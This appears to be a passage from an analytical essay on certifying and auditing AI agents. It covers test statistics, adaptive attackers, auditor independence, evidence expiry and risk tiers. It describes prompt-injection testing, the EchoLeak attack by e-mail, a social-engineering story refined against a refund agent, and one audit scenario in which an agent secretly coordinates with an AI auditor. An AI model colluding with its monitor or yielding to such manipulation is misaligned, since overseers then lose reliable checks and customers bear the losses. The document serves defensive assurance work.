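The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluation was more rigorous, not that the product has more security functions. Two identical firewalls could hold different levels. They would block the same attacks, but the buyer of the one with the higher level would have better grounds for believing the vendor's description. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) cites this separation between rigor of evaluation and security functions as a precedent for its own work on agents.

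AgentStripes rates one released version of an agent on 40 capabilities, such as keeping runs within limits and protecting passwords. Each capability gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and a separate grade for the evidence behind it:

| Source of the evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 (0.90 for three capabilities that no run could show) |
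| The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| A published set of tests that anyone can run again | 0.95 |
| The assessor's own test environment | 1.00 |
| Tests by a party independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 |

The score for a capability is its rating divided by 3, multiplied by the credit. A strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation therefore scores higher (1 × 0.50 = 0.50) than an adequate one that the assessor found in the code (0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47). Naik and colleagues recognise this problem and report the ratings and the evidence separately beside the score. They also cap the overall result at two of seven "stripes" unless someone has shown the agent's safety behaviour in actual runs.

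An audit scheme could use the same kind of cap. An agent that moves money, for instance, could be ineligible for the upper levels without a hostile test, however good its documentation is.

The two levels in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme also use the same list of controls, the AI Controls Matrix, and differ mainly in who checks them. The Alliance does not mention hostile testing of agents in its description of the levels. A vendor could therefore reach Level 2 with only an outsider's review of its records, even though a Level 1 vendor might have spent months attacking its own agent.

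*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes assurance levels for the companies that develop the most advanced models. The levels range from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that can withstand deception by the company. This scale combines the strength, independence and freshness of the evidence into one number, which is convenient for a regulator but gives a buyer less information about which of the three is weak.

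### What a clean test result proves

A perfect score can still leave room for a serious failure rate. The calculation for the 50 test cases in the Cloud Security Alliance's draft works for any number *n* of independent tests. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

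*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The table shows what could happen if the true rate were at the upper limit and attackers made 1,000 attempts.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60 | Almost 100% |
| 417 | 0.7% | 7 | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
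| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

The 417 tests are ElevenLabs' average per category. Limebear doesn't report how many tests the agents failed or how the tests were divided between the 14 categories, so 0.7% is the limit if the agents passed every test and the tests were spread evenly. One failure in 417 tests would raise the limit to about 1.1%, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. Two failures would raise it to about 1.5%, because the 3 becomes 6.3.

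Testing many categories also makes a lucky result more likely. If attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time in all 14 categories, there would be about an even chance that at least one category would show no failures. To be 95% confident about every category at once, a buyer would have to accept an upper limit of about 1.4% on the attack success rate in each.

Showing that the risk is acceptably low by testing alone would take a very large number of tests. If the shop expects 1,000 attempts a year and wants at most a 5% chance that any succeeds, the failure rate would have to be below about 0.005%. To support that, the assessor would need about 58,000 tests without a failure.

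The refund agent probably doesn't need that many tests. Seven wrongful refunds of $200 would cost $1,400, which the shop can afford as long as the payment software limits the total. But one successful attempt against the search agent could expose every salary in the company. The number of tests should therefore depend on how much harm a single failure could do and how many attempts the vendor expects. It may be easier to reduce that harm than to prove that failures are rare.

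### Why attackers break the arithmetic

The calculation treats future attacks as random draws from the same pool as the tests. This is roughly true of ordinary mistakes, such as misread order numbers, but not of an attacker who tries ten approaches, finds that a story about a dying relative almost works, and improves it until it does. The attacker will then reuse the story and may sell it to others, so most of the next 1,000 attempts could be copies of that one successful attack.

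The tests may not be independent either, because testers often reword the same trick. Suppose the 417 tests consist of about 42 tricks in ten wordings each, and results for two wordings of the same trick have a correlation of 0.5. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the size of a cluster and *ρ* is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 417 tests provide about as much information as 76 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.7% to about 4%.

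Repeating the same attack is still useful, because an agent may resist it four times and give in on the fifth. Naik and colleagues' AgentStripes specification for demonstrating safety behaviour requires at least 20 prompt injection cases, each run at least five times, and counts a single failure in any run against the agent. If an attack works one time in five, five runs have a 67% chance of exposing it. But the 100 runs still contain only 20 different cases, so passing them all rules out only attack success rates above about 14% across cases of that kind. The developer must also not have seen the cases, because it could otherwise fix the agent's responses to those 20 and change nothing else.

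Testing an agent against a fixed list of attacks can't prove that it would withstand an attacker who adapts, however large the sample. A test report should therefore state what the attacker knew about the agent, how many tries the attacker had at each task and whether it could learn from failures. Without these details, a buyer can't compare figures such as Anthropic's 9% and 57% with another vendor's.

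### Who pays, who tests and who certifies

All these numbers come from somebody, and that person may benefit from a good result. AIUC-1 divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard and accrediting auditors | AIUC |
| Finding gaps and helping the vendor close them | AIUC, with the vendor |
| Choosing the auditor | The vendor |
| Testing the agent | AIUC |
| Auditing policies and controls | The accredited auditor |
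| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Selling insurance for the agent | AIUC |

According to an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, AIUC also helps fix gaps. This service is sensible, but it means AIUC later tests fixes that its own staff may have suggested. If a fix doesn't work, the tester may have to report that a colleague's advice was bad.

Sources differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor does. AIUC says it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment materials, and Sensiba's page on *AIUC-1* also says that the auditor's report goes to AIUC. It would help buyers to know whether AIUC has ever refused a certificate that an auditor recommended, or issued one against an auditor's advice.

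Zeltser points out that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. A vendor that expects a strict auditor to find problems can hire a less strict one.

He sees a larger problem in AIUC's combination of roles. He compares it to the credit-rating model, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

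The founders reply that AIUC itself would bear the loss on a badly certified agent. This is somewhat persuasive, because rating agencies did not insure the bonds they rated, and a firm that pays when it is wrong should be more careful. But the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. If another insurer paid the claims and AIUC earned only a commission on the policies, a bad certificate would cost AIUC at most part of its income.

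As an example with invented figures, suppose AIUC earns $60,000 a year from a vendor whose agent has a weakness that adds a 2% chance of a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $20,000, so AIUC would still gain by certifying the agent even if it paid the whole claim. If it paid only a tenth, its expected loss would be $2,000. An insurer can also charge more for a risky agent instead of refusing the certificate.

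The incentive is weakest for harm that never leads to an insurance claim. A customer whose address leaks may not find out which company was responsible, and a vendor may hold the certificate without buying the insurance.

AIUC advises financial institutions that they can start with an assessment by the team that owns the agent, have a separate internal function challenge it, and have internal audit check both. It recommends considering outside assessors when the company lacks expertise, independence or access to evidence, and when the agent has substantial autonomy or authority, or affects customers, markets or critical operations. This is a reasonable way to scale independence, though the advice comes from a company that sells outside assessment.

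An outsider isn't automatically disinterested. BSI notes that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, many of them AI developers themselves.

### Grading independence

An auditor with no financial stake in the result may still repeat the agent's mistakes. Suppose an outside firm checks the refund agent's decisions with a language model from the same family as the agent's. If a false story leads the agent to approve a refund, it may well lead the firm's model to accept that decision.

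In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading three aspects of independence from 0 to 3. They use "substrate" to mean the technical parts an AI system depends on.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's tools share with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions and software | The agent itself |
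| 1 | Another team with the same management | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | The operator or provider, as with ordinary logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | A different vendor's model and tools | The provider, but only before it commits the records to a tamper-evident log |
| 3 | An outside body that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI components, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Only someone who compromises the secure hardware that produced the records |

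The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who used the agent's own model and relied on the agent's account of its actions would get 0. If the auditor's tools have an undisclosed origin, the middle grade can't exceed 1.

Under this rubric, an accredited firm that a vendor pays to audit its agent gets a 2 for control. The overall grade would still be 1 if the firm based its opinion on ordinary logs that the vendor could edit. For the same reason, if AIUC and the auditors have AI write the attacks or judge the answers, it matters which models they use.

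Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often an audit would report a fault that the agent had missed. They multiply the chance that the auditor's tools catch the fault by the chance that the auditor reports what it finds. If the records can't reveal the fault, the result is zero. They apply this to four faults in an agent that checks invoices: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice, an altered log, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor.

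| Audit | Grades | Average over the four faults | Hardest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, unrelated tools, records from secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, unrelated tools, records from secure hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
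| Regulator's auditor, unrelated tools, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 46.5% | 0% |

The last column matters most when an attacker can choose the fault. In this model, the internal team with different tools and better records does far better than the outside firm that uses the same AI model as the agent.

These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and nobody has measured them in real audits. For example, the 5.9% of hidden instructions caught by the internal team in the first row is an assumed 60% chance of reporting multiplied by an assumed 9.9% chance of detection. Other plausible values give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out what human auditors find on their own, and it ignores false alarms, so an auditor who flagged everything would look perfect. The zeros are more robust, since an auditor can't detect a rewritten log if the rewriting leaves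 no trace.

The overall grade can also mislead. The internal team in the third row has a grade of 1, but in the model it does better on the hardest fault than an audit with a 2 on every scale (45.8%). A certificate should therefore list all three grades.

Choosing reviewers who differ from one another helps more than adding reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. The formula for clusters of tests applies here too. With a correlation of 0.44 between the judges, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44) is about 2, and even an unlimited number of such judges would provide no more information than 2.3 independent ones.

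A record can also be authentic but incomplete. A company that applied the protocol to its own records of web pages had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of each page. In 74 cases, its software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. The refund agent's log could have the same fault if it kept only the latest 10,000 calls. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether it is complete, which population it covers and what it leaves out.

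### Whether two auditors would agree

Two competent auditors who examined the search agent separately might reach different results. Naik and colleagues tested this for AgentStripes, using language models as the auditors. Panels of three models rated 30 public code repositories that contained agents, and fixed rules turned the ratings into stripes.

When a new panel judged the same files, 27 of the 30 results matched. In another comparison, of 22 repositories, the panel and most of the file selections changed, and only 11 results matched. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.79 in the first comparison and 0.09 in the second.

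The second figure is so low partly because most agents received one stripe, which makes many matches likely by chance. Still, the choice of files clearly affected the ratings. In a separate test on nine repositories, the researchers put files whose names suggested a safeguard at the front of the selection, which changed 23 of 54 safety ratings.

Missing files also kept the panel from determining a level for 12 of the 30 agents. In every case the repository contained the material the panel needed, but the selection had left it out. The researchers reported a range for these agents, such as "zero to one stripe". Nine of the ranges started at zero, whereas no agent had scored zero under an earlier rule for missing evidence. The researchers changed the rule after seeing the first results. A certificate should likewise distinguish "failed" from "could not check", because a vendor can fix the second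 by handing over a file.

High agreement among the judges doesn't prove that their ratings were right, because the judges all came from one model family and could share blind spots. Nobody compared them with human auditors, who might agree more or less often.

The experiment suggests that a scheme should specify what an auditor must examine before specifying how to weigh it. For the search agent, the list could include the live permission settings, the code that displays answers and a random sample of 200 queries. If each auditor chooses the sample, a vendor might pass or fail depending on which queries the auditor picked. A scheme could also have a second auditor repeat a few assessments each year, without seeing the first result, and publish how often the two agreed. None of the agent maturity, readiness and governance models that Naik and colleagues examined reported such a figure for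 its own levels.

### How quickly evidence goes out of date

According to Fin, AIUC-1's 12-month certificate requires quarterly tests to stay valid. LRQA describes each round as thousands of simulated attacks. But Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results separately.

A fault that appears at a random moment between quarterly tests will exist for about six and a half weeks on average before the next test. The agent may change several times in a quarter. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 ten weeks after publishing the model's test results, so an agent could move to a new model and run on it for weeks before anyone tested the agent against attacks.

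The Cloud Security Alliance's draft proposed continuous certification instead, with monitoring between audits. Automated monitoring can report within minutes that someone has switched off a filter or given the agent a new tool. It can also raise an alarm when one caller receives too many refunds. But it can't show whether the agent would resist an attack that nobody has tried. Somebody also has to understand the alarms, which OpenAI's responders failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in.

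Continuous monitoring and quarterly test attacks therefore cover different failures, and an agent like the refund agent needs both. For a small internal agent with read-only access to a staff handbook, it could reasonably be enough to monitor its settings and test it once a year.

Different kinds of evidence also go out of date at different speeds. A policy on who may approve refunds could stay accurate for a year. A configuration export is reliable only until someone changes the configuration, which could be the same day. Adversarial test results lose value when the model changes or attackers develop new attacks. A single expiry date for the whole certificate hides these differences, so each piece of evidence should have its own.

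Vendors can't combine old and new results into a larger sample unless the agent and the attackers have stayed the same. If neither changed all year, four quarters of 417 tests each without a failure would lower the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.7% to about 0.2%.

### Changes that reopen the assessment

AIUC defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the agent's importance to the business, its risk, the effectiveness of a control, the approved limits of its use, or an earlier conclusion about it. The table shows how AIUC's long list of triggers applies to the two agents.

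| What changes | Example | What the assessor should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model, provider or safety settings | The vendor moves to a cheaper model | Nearly all the hostile tests |
| Prompts, filters or sources | The search agent starts reading chat messages | Prompt injection through the new source |
| Data and rights to it | The archive now includes medical notes | Access by role, and leaks |
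| Tools and outside communication | The refund agent can send e-mail | Tool calls, and leaks through the new tool |
| Permissions and approval limits | The refund cap rises to $2,000 | Limits and fraud tests |
| Memory, autonomy or sub-agents | The refund agent remembers callers | Attacks spread over several calls |
| Monitoring and human oversight | The night-shift approver leaves | Alarms, escalation and the stop button |
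| Hosting or a critical supplier | The vendor changes its cloud provider | Separation between customers, and recovery |
| Scale, country or purpose | HR uses the search agent to choose whom to dismiss | The risk assessment itself, then fairness tests |
| Threats and incidents | Someone publishes a new attack | That attack, even if the agent is unchanged |

The last row requires someone outside the development team to pay attention, because no software release will trigger it.

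AIUC-1 already requires vendors to decide which changes need formal approval (E004). Its examples include a new model, a material change to the main prompt, the addition or removal of guardrails, and anything else that moves performance on the vendor's tests by 10% in either direction. The 10% threshold is a poor measure of security. Suppose an update raises the share of successful attacks from 0.1% to 1%. Ten times as many attacks now succeed, but the share that the agent resists falls by less than one percentage point, from 99.9% to 99.0%. A scheme should set a separate threshold for successful attacks.

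E004 also concerns approval inside the vendor. It doesn't require the vendor to inform AIUC or the vendor's own customers, who may have bought the product because of the certificate. AIUC suggests that financial institutions record whether an assessed system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. If a certificate's public entry showed such a status, a buyer could see that a change was under review.

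AgentStripes, by Naik and colleagues, is stricter. A result lapses with every new release, and ratings from runs also lapse when the provider changes the underlying model. Results older than a year need reassessment before reuse. These rules are clear and hard to evade, but a vendor that releases software every day would never have a valid result. AIUC prefers to repeat only the tests that a change affects, which is more practical, provided that the vendor has to prove what the change did not affect.

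### The refund agent gets an e-mail tool

Suppose the shop wants its certified refund agent to e-mail return labels to customers, but the certificate doesn't cover sending e-mail. Under AIUC's advice, the shop should revisit its approval before it gives callers access to the e-mail tool, even if the next annual audit is eight months away.

The assessor first has to work out what the new tool lets a caller do. Until now, a caller who tricked the agent could hear about her own orders. With the tool, she might get the agent to send a message to someone else in the shop's name. She still shouldn't be able to send anyone the customer list, because the order system opens only her own records. The assessor can confirm this quickly by requesting another customer's record directly from the order system.

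How much testing the e-mail tool needs depends on its design. If the agent can write anything to any address, the assessor has to try to trick it into misusing the tool. It would take at least 300 varied attempts, all unsuccessful, to bring the upper limit on the attack success rate down to 1%, and a persistent attacker might still get through. If the e-mail service accepts only the address already on the customer's file and a fixed message with a label attached, the assessor can send the service a dozen forbidden requests. The service applies the same rule each time, so the assessor learns more from a dozen well-chosen requests than from hundreds of conversations with the agent.

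The fixed design leaves a few combinations to check. If the agent has permission to change the address on a caller's file, the caller might persuade it to do so before it sends the label. Customers may also reply to the e-mail. If the agent reads those replies, e-mail is also an input, and the assessor needs to test it with hostile messages.

The assessor can skip the voice tests if neither the model nor the voice software has changed. The same goes for most of the payment tests, though requesting a $201 refund takes a minute and would reveal whether someone altered the payment software during the update. If developers also rewrote the main prompt to explain the new tool, the assessor can skip fewer tests, because the new wording could affect how the agent treats refund requests.

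The shop could then switch on the tool under a conditional approval, with a review of every outgoing message for the first 30 days. The certificate would list the e-mail tool, the fixed message and the date of the new tests, while the older results would keep their original dates. If the shop later let the agent write its own messages, the dozen requests would no longer be enough, and the assessor would have to run the longer test.

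## One bar for all agents, or a bar that rises with risk

The shop's new e-mail tool needed only a dozen test requests because the scheme let the amount of testing depend on the tool's design. Uniform controls would put the refund agent, the search agent and the bot that gives opening hours through the same tests, while proportionate controls would give the bot a much shorter audit. Financial audit and cybersecurity have tried versions of both approaches.

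### The case for scaling

A week spent attacking the opening-hours bot may show an assessor only that a persistent user can make it write something rude, while a week spent on the search agent could prevent a leak of a company's salary data.

This matters more when assessors are scarce. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of that market. AIUC-1 still had only one accredited auditor in May 2026. If every agent needs a full audit, vendors will have to wait, and some will sell uncertified agents in the meantime.

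A uniform bar would also burden small vendors more than large ones. A $60,000 audit would cost 15% of a year's sales for a vendor that sells $400,000 worth of software, but 0.15% for one that sells $40 million. American financial audit has the same problem. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the agency that audits the US government for Congress, found that larger companies paid more to comply but that the cost weighed more heavily on smaller ones. A small vendor with a harmless agent might leave the market because of an audit designed for riskier agents.

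Scaling audit requirements works best where a few products carry most of the risk. About 19% of the companies that report to the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). The risk from agents may be less concentrated, because a cheap agent from a two-person firm can read as many salary files as an expensive one.

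### The case for one bar

A uniform bar works even when nobody knows which agents are dangerous. Anyone who sorted assistants by their users would have given Microsoft 365 Copilot a light audit, but the EchoLeak attack reached it through e-mail. An agent's use can also change after it has been sorted, as when the head of HR starts asking a search agent whom to make redundant.

A single bar also avoids arguments over which tier an agent belongs in. If a lower tier would save a vendor $50,000, the vendor will work to qualify for it, and the assessor may have to refuse its own customer.

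A light audit produces little evidence about whether the agent needed a stricter one. If assessors never attack supposedly harmless agents, they won't discover which ones are dangerous or correct the rule that misclassified them. Attackers can also read certificates, and they can use published low tiers to find the agents that have had the least testing.

A single bar high enough for the search agent would make the opening-hours bot's vendor pay for tests the bot doesn't need, but a bar that most vendors can afford may be too low for the search agent. A commercial scheme that needs customers has an incentive to set the lower bar.

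### What it costs to misplace an agent

A hypothetical scheme certifies 100 agents, 10 of which are high-risk. At invented prices, a full audit costs $60,000 and a light one $10,000.

- Full audits for all: 100 × $60,000 = $6.0 million
- Tiers with no mistakes: (10 × $60,000) + (90 × $10,000) = $1.5 million
- Tiers with two high-risk agents misplaced: (8 × $60,000) + (92 × $10,000) = $1.4 million

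Misplacing two agents makes the tiered scheme cheaper, because they got a light audit when they needed a full one. The scheme saves $4.6 million compared with full audits for all, or $2.3 million for each misplaced agent. Tiering therefore saves money overall unless the misplaced agents add more than $2.3 million each in expected loss.

If the scheme misplaces *m* of the 10 high-risk agents, the break-even loss for each is $4.5 million ÷ *m* + $50,000.

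| High-risk agents misplaced | Cost of the tiered audits | Break-even loss for each misplaced agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.45 million | $4.55 million |
| 2 | $1.40 million | $2.30 million |
| 5 | $1.25 million | $0.95 million |
| 10 | $1.00 million | $0.50 million |

The expected loss is the cost of a serious fault multiplied by the chance that a full audit would have led the vendor to fix it and a light one would not. If that chance is 20% and two agents are misplaced, full audits for all agents are worthwhile only if a fault costs at least $11.5 million. The refund agent can't lose that much, because its payment software would limit a two-day fraud to $192,000. An agent that can leak a whole country's medical records might easily cause a larger loss. The case for tiers is therefore strongest for agents whose possible losses are capped.

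A scheme can also pay to sort agents more accurately. Suppose an outsider checks each agent's accounts, tools and data sources for $1,000 per agent, or $100,000 in total, and finds both misplaced agents. Fully auditing those two costs another $100,000. The combined $200,000 is worth spending if each misplaced agent would otherwise have added more than $100,000 in expected loss, so a scheme should usually try this check long before it gives every agent a full audit.

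The total doesn't show that vendors save on audits while much of the loss may fall on customers who had no say. Misplaced agents may also be worse than the average high-risk agent, because a vendor with something to hide has the most reason to understate its agent's capabilities.

### The American exemption for small companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers a company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also record it. Section 404(a) requires the management of every public company to assess these controls each year. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to test them and give an opinion, but many companies are exempt from the audit requirement.

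The main exemption depends on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float below $75 million have never had to comply with part (b), and Congress made their exemption permanent in 2010. In 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. Since 2020, companies with a float of up to $700 million have also been exempt if their revenue is below $100 million. Every company must still assess its controls, but the evidence it must provide depends on its size and how recently it listed.

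The outside opinion is expensive. GAO found that the median audit fee at 98 companies rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption. It had risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies prepare early. These figures are only a rough guide to the opinion's cost, because the companies were not a representative sample and auditors don't bill separately for the opinion on controls.

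The benefit is harder to measure. The table uses SEC figures for 2014–2016, which GAO reproduces, to show how often companies had to correct a material error in their published accounts.

| Type of company | Outside opinion on controls? | Average share with a material correction each year |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Required | 1.5% |
| Medium-sized | Required | 2.7% |
| Small | Exempt | 2.5% |
| Newly listed, with special exemption | Exempt | 4.0% |

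Small exempt companies did about as well as medium-sized companies that had the outside opinion. But many small companies have little or no revenue, and the SEC notes that such companies tend to make fewer of these corrections anyway. The newly listed companies are younger, which could explain part of their higher rate.

Comparing companies before and after a rule change is more informative. The SEC cites a study of the 2020 exemption for companies with low revenue, which found no significant decline in the quality of their controls or accounts. A 2011 study by SEC staff concluded that auditors' tests had generally revealed weaknesses that management had not disclosed. Both findings could be right, because auditing standards and technology have changed a great deal since the early years of the law.

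Self-assessment also lets a company comply with part (a) by admitting the same problem every year, a weakness that an agent scheme could easily copy. About 25% of the smallest category of companies reported ineffective controls four years in a row, compared with about 4% of medium-sized companies and 0.4% of large ones, though small companies have fewer staff and would probably do worse under any rule.

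Full audits also miss a lot. GAO cites a 2023 study which found that, of companies that later had to correct their accounts, only 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the error or the year before, while the rest had received a favourable one. If full audits of agents missed faults at a similar rate, putting an agent in the right tier would prevent less harm than the break-even calculation might suggest.

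In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the threshold to $2 billion and giving every newly listed company, whatever its size, five years before the full rules apply. This would exempt another 1,596 companies from the outside opinion, about 60% of those that now need one. The SEC estimates that the whole proposal, which also reduces other disclosures, would save companies about $1.9 billion a year.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but objects that about 81% of companies would, by default, disclose less and need no outside opinion. Congress designed the exemption for newly listed companies to be temporary, with set conditions for leaving it. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, also supports simplification but has reservations about the exemptions. Its members would lose fees because of them, but the concern is reasonable.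 A tier that starts as an exception for small companies can grow to cover most of the market without new evidence that those companies have become safer.

### Staying below the line

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Economists look for this by comparing the number of companies just below the threshold with the number a smooth curve would predict.

Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected public floats from companies' annual reports for 1993–2015. He sorted them into $1 million bands and fitted a curve to the bands away from the $75 million line. He found no detectable cluster below the line before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Afterwards, there were about 13% more observations between $66 million and $75 million than expected (151 above an expected 1,121). Nearly all of the excess came from 2003–2009.

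Research that Dharmapala cites found that companies lowered their float by cutting investment, paying out more cash to shareholders and releasing bad news in the quarter when the float was measured. Some also counted more of their shares as belonging to insiders. This last method is the most worrying for an agent scheme, because the companies changed only how they classified the shares.

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary by the economists Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu, reports significant clusters of companies below the $25 million, $75 million and $700 million thresholds. From the size of these clusters, the economists estimate that the rules cost a company at the margin $122,000 a year at the $75 million threshold and $743,000 at the $700 million threshold, net of any benefits to the company.

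Dharmapala, by contrast, thinks the small excess at $75 million casts doubt on claims that the rules are a heavy burden, though he concedes that companies might also leave their float alone because lowering it is expensive. Both interpretations depend on the cost of avoiding the rule, which nobody can observe directly. Columbia Business School quotes Ewens as saying that manipulating the float takes time and energy, and that a growing company will eventually cross the line.

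A vendor can avoid a threshold for agents much more easily. It can relabel its agent as a copilot in an afternoon, or split the refund agent into one agent that talks to callers and another that pays them. It can do either without sacrificing growth, so clusters below a threshold for agents could be larger and last longer than those in the stock market.

Avoiding a stricter audit is welcome when it reduces risk. If payments above $100 bring a stricter audit and the shop lowers its cap from $200 to $99, a thief can take less in each refund. Keeping the old limit but splitting each refund into three payments would also avoid the audit, but the thief could take just as much. A scheme should therefore set thresholds on quantities that determine the possible harm, such as the total an agent can pay out before anyone notices, and measure those quantities across the whole agentic system. It should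 also measure them over a period, since the shop could easily lower a limit just for the day of the assessment.

### One set of controls, two levels of proof

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, sets the same five technical controls for all organisations, whatever their risk: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs it and a certification body marks the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the controls on the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

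Buyers can understand this quickly because the controls are the same, and "Plus" means that somebody outside the organisation tested them. But an organisation with a lot to lose can choose the questionnaire unless a customer or contract requires more. Organisations may seldom choose stronger proof voluntarily. In the United States, fewer than 6% of the companies exempt from the outside opinion on controls chose to get one in 2024, according to the SEC.

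The British government has reported that organisations with the five controls make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. The figure probably overstates the controls' effect, because careful organisations are more likely to adopt them. It also doesn't measure how much the assessor's tests add to the questionnaire.

One list of requirements suits offices because most run similar laptops and e-mail accounts. Agents vary more, but they all have accounts, settings and people who can change them, so an audit scheme could use one short list for those parts. It would still have to decide separately which agents need a test of payment limits.

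### How often the right tier is unclear

The EU's AI Act depends much more on sorting systems by risk. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI tried to use a draft of the Act to classify 106 AI systems used in business. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk. The right category for the other 40% was unclear.

Those figures measure how many cases were doubtful, not how many were decided wrongly. Lawmakers have since changed the text, and the duties for the listed purposes don't apply until December 2027, so regulators have had little occasion to overrule a company's choice. Still, a scheme for agents needs a rule for doubtful cases.

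By appliedAI's percentages, 100 systems would include 18 clear high-risk cases and 40 unclear ones. At the audit prices from the earlier example, the total would be $1.9 million if all the unclear cases got light audits and $3.9 million if they got full audits. Full audits for all 100 systems would cost $6 million. The scheme could therefore send every unclear case to the upper tier and still keep about half of the possible saving from scaling ($2.1 million of $4.1 million).

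Narrower questions could remove much of the doubt. For example, an assessor can check whether an agent has a working payment credential by trying to make a payment, rather than judging whether it "poses a significant risk", which is open to argument.

### What a buyer can read from a certificate

Audit reports with the same name can cover different things. A SOC 2 report normally covers security and may add any of four other subjects, which gives 16 combinations. Each combination can be Type 1 or Type 2, so there are 32 kinds of SOC 2 report, before counting differences in the controls that each company chooses. A buyer who only checks whether a vendor "has SOC 2" could treat a snapshot of one company's security design as equal to a year's evidence on all five subjects at another.

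Buyers may treat even a detailed certificate as a yes or no. In the AI governance newsletter article *Agentic AI gets a trust mark. Does it mean anything?*, Dennis advises companies to make AIUC-1 status one of their minimum requirements for buying agents. This is better than relying on a vendor's own answers, but it could lead a buyer to assume that a certified bot that gives opening hours and a certified agent that handles payments have been equally well tested.

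In *Coarse Grades* (2018), Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen used economic theory to show that a voluntary scheme can sometimes inform the public better with a few broad grades than with exact scores. Sellers of middling quality may stay out of a scheme that publishes exact scores, and buyers then learn nothing about them individually.

For example, suppose that agents' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that buyers pay $1,000 for each point they expect, and that a certificate costs $40,000. If the certificate reports exact scores, only vendors at 80 or above apply. Buyers then expect 40 points from an uncertified agent, so a vendor with a score of 70 would pay $40,000 to gain $30,000. If the certificate reports only whether an agent scored at least 50, buyers expect 75 points from a certified agent and 25 from an uncertified one. Passing then raises an agent's price by $50,000, so every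 vendor at 50 or above applies.

Buyers learn a great deal from exact scores about the top fifth of agents but little about the rest, while a simple pass mark gives them some information about every agent. Measured by variance, exact scores leave 51% of the buyers' original uncertainty, and the pass mark leaves 25%. If the certificate cost only $10,000, vendors would apply with any agent scoring 20 points or more, and exact scores would leave less than 1%. Detailed grades therefore suit cheap audits and mandatory schemes, while an expensive voluntary scheme may do better with only a few grades.

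This theory treats quality as a single number, which is a serious limitation for agents. A buyer of a payment agent wants to know about payment tests, which an overall grade doesn't show. A short label could state the level and list the main tests behind it. A modest example is the box that American companies' annual reports have had since 2020, which shows whether the report includes the auditor's opinion on controls. Two representatives of credit-rating agencies told GAO they would have more confidence in an exempt company's accounts if it chose to get the opinion, while another said the choice might not affect a rating.

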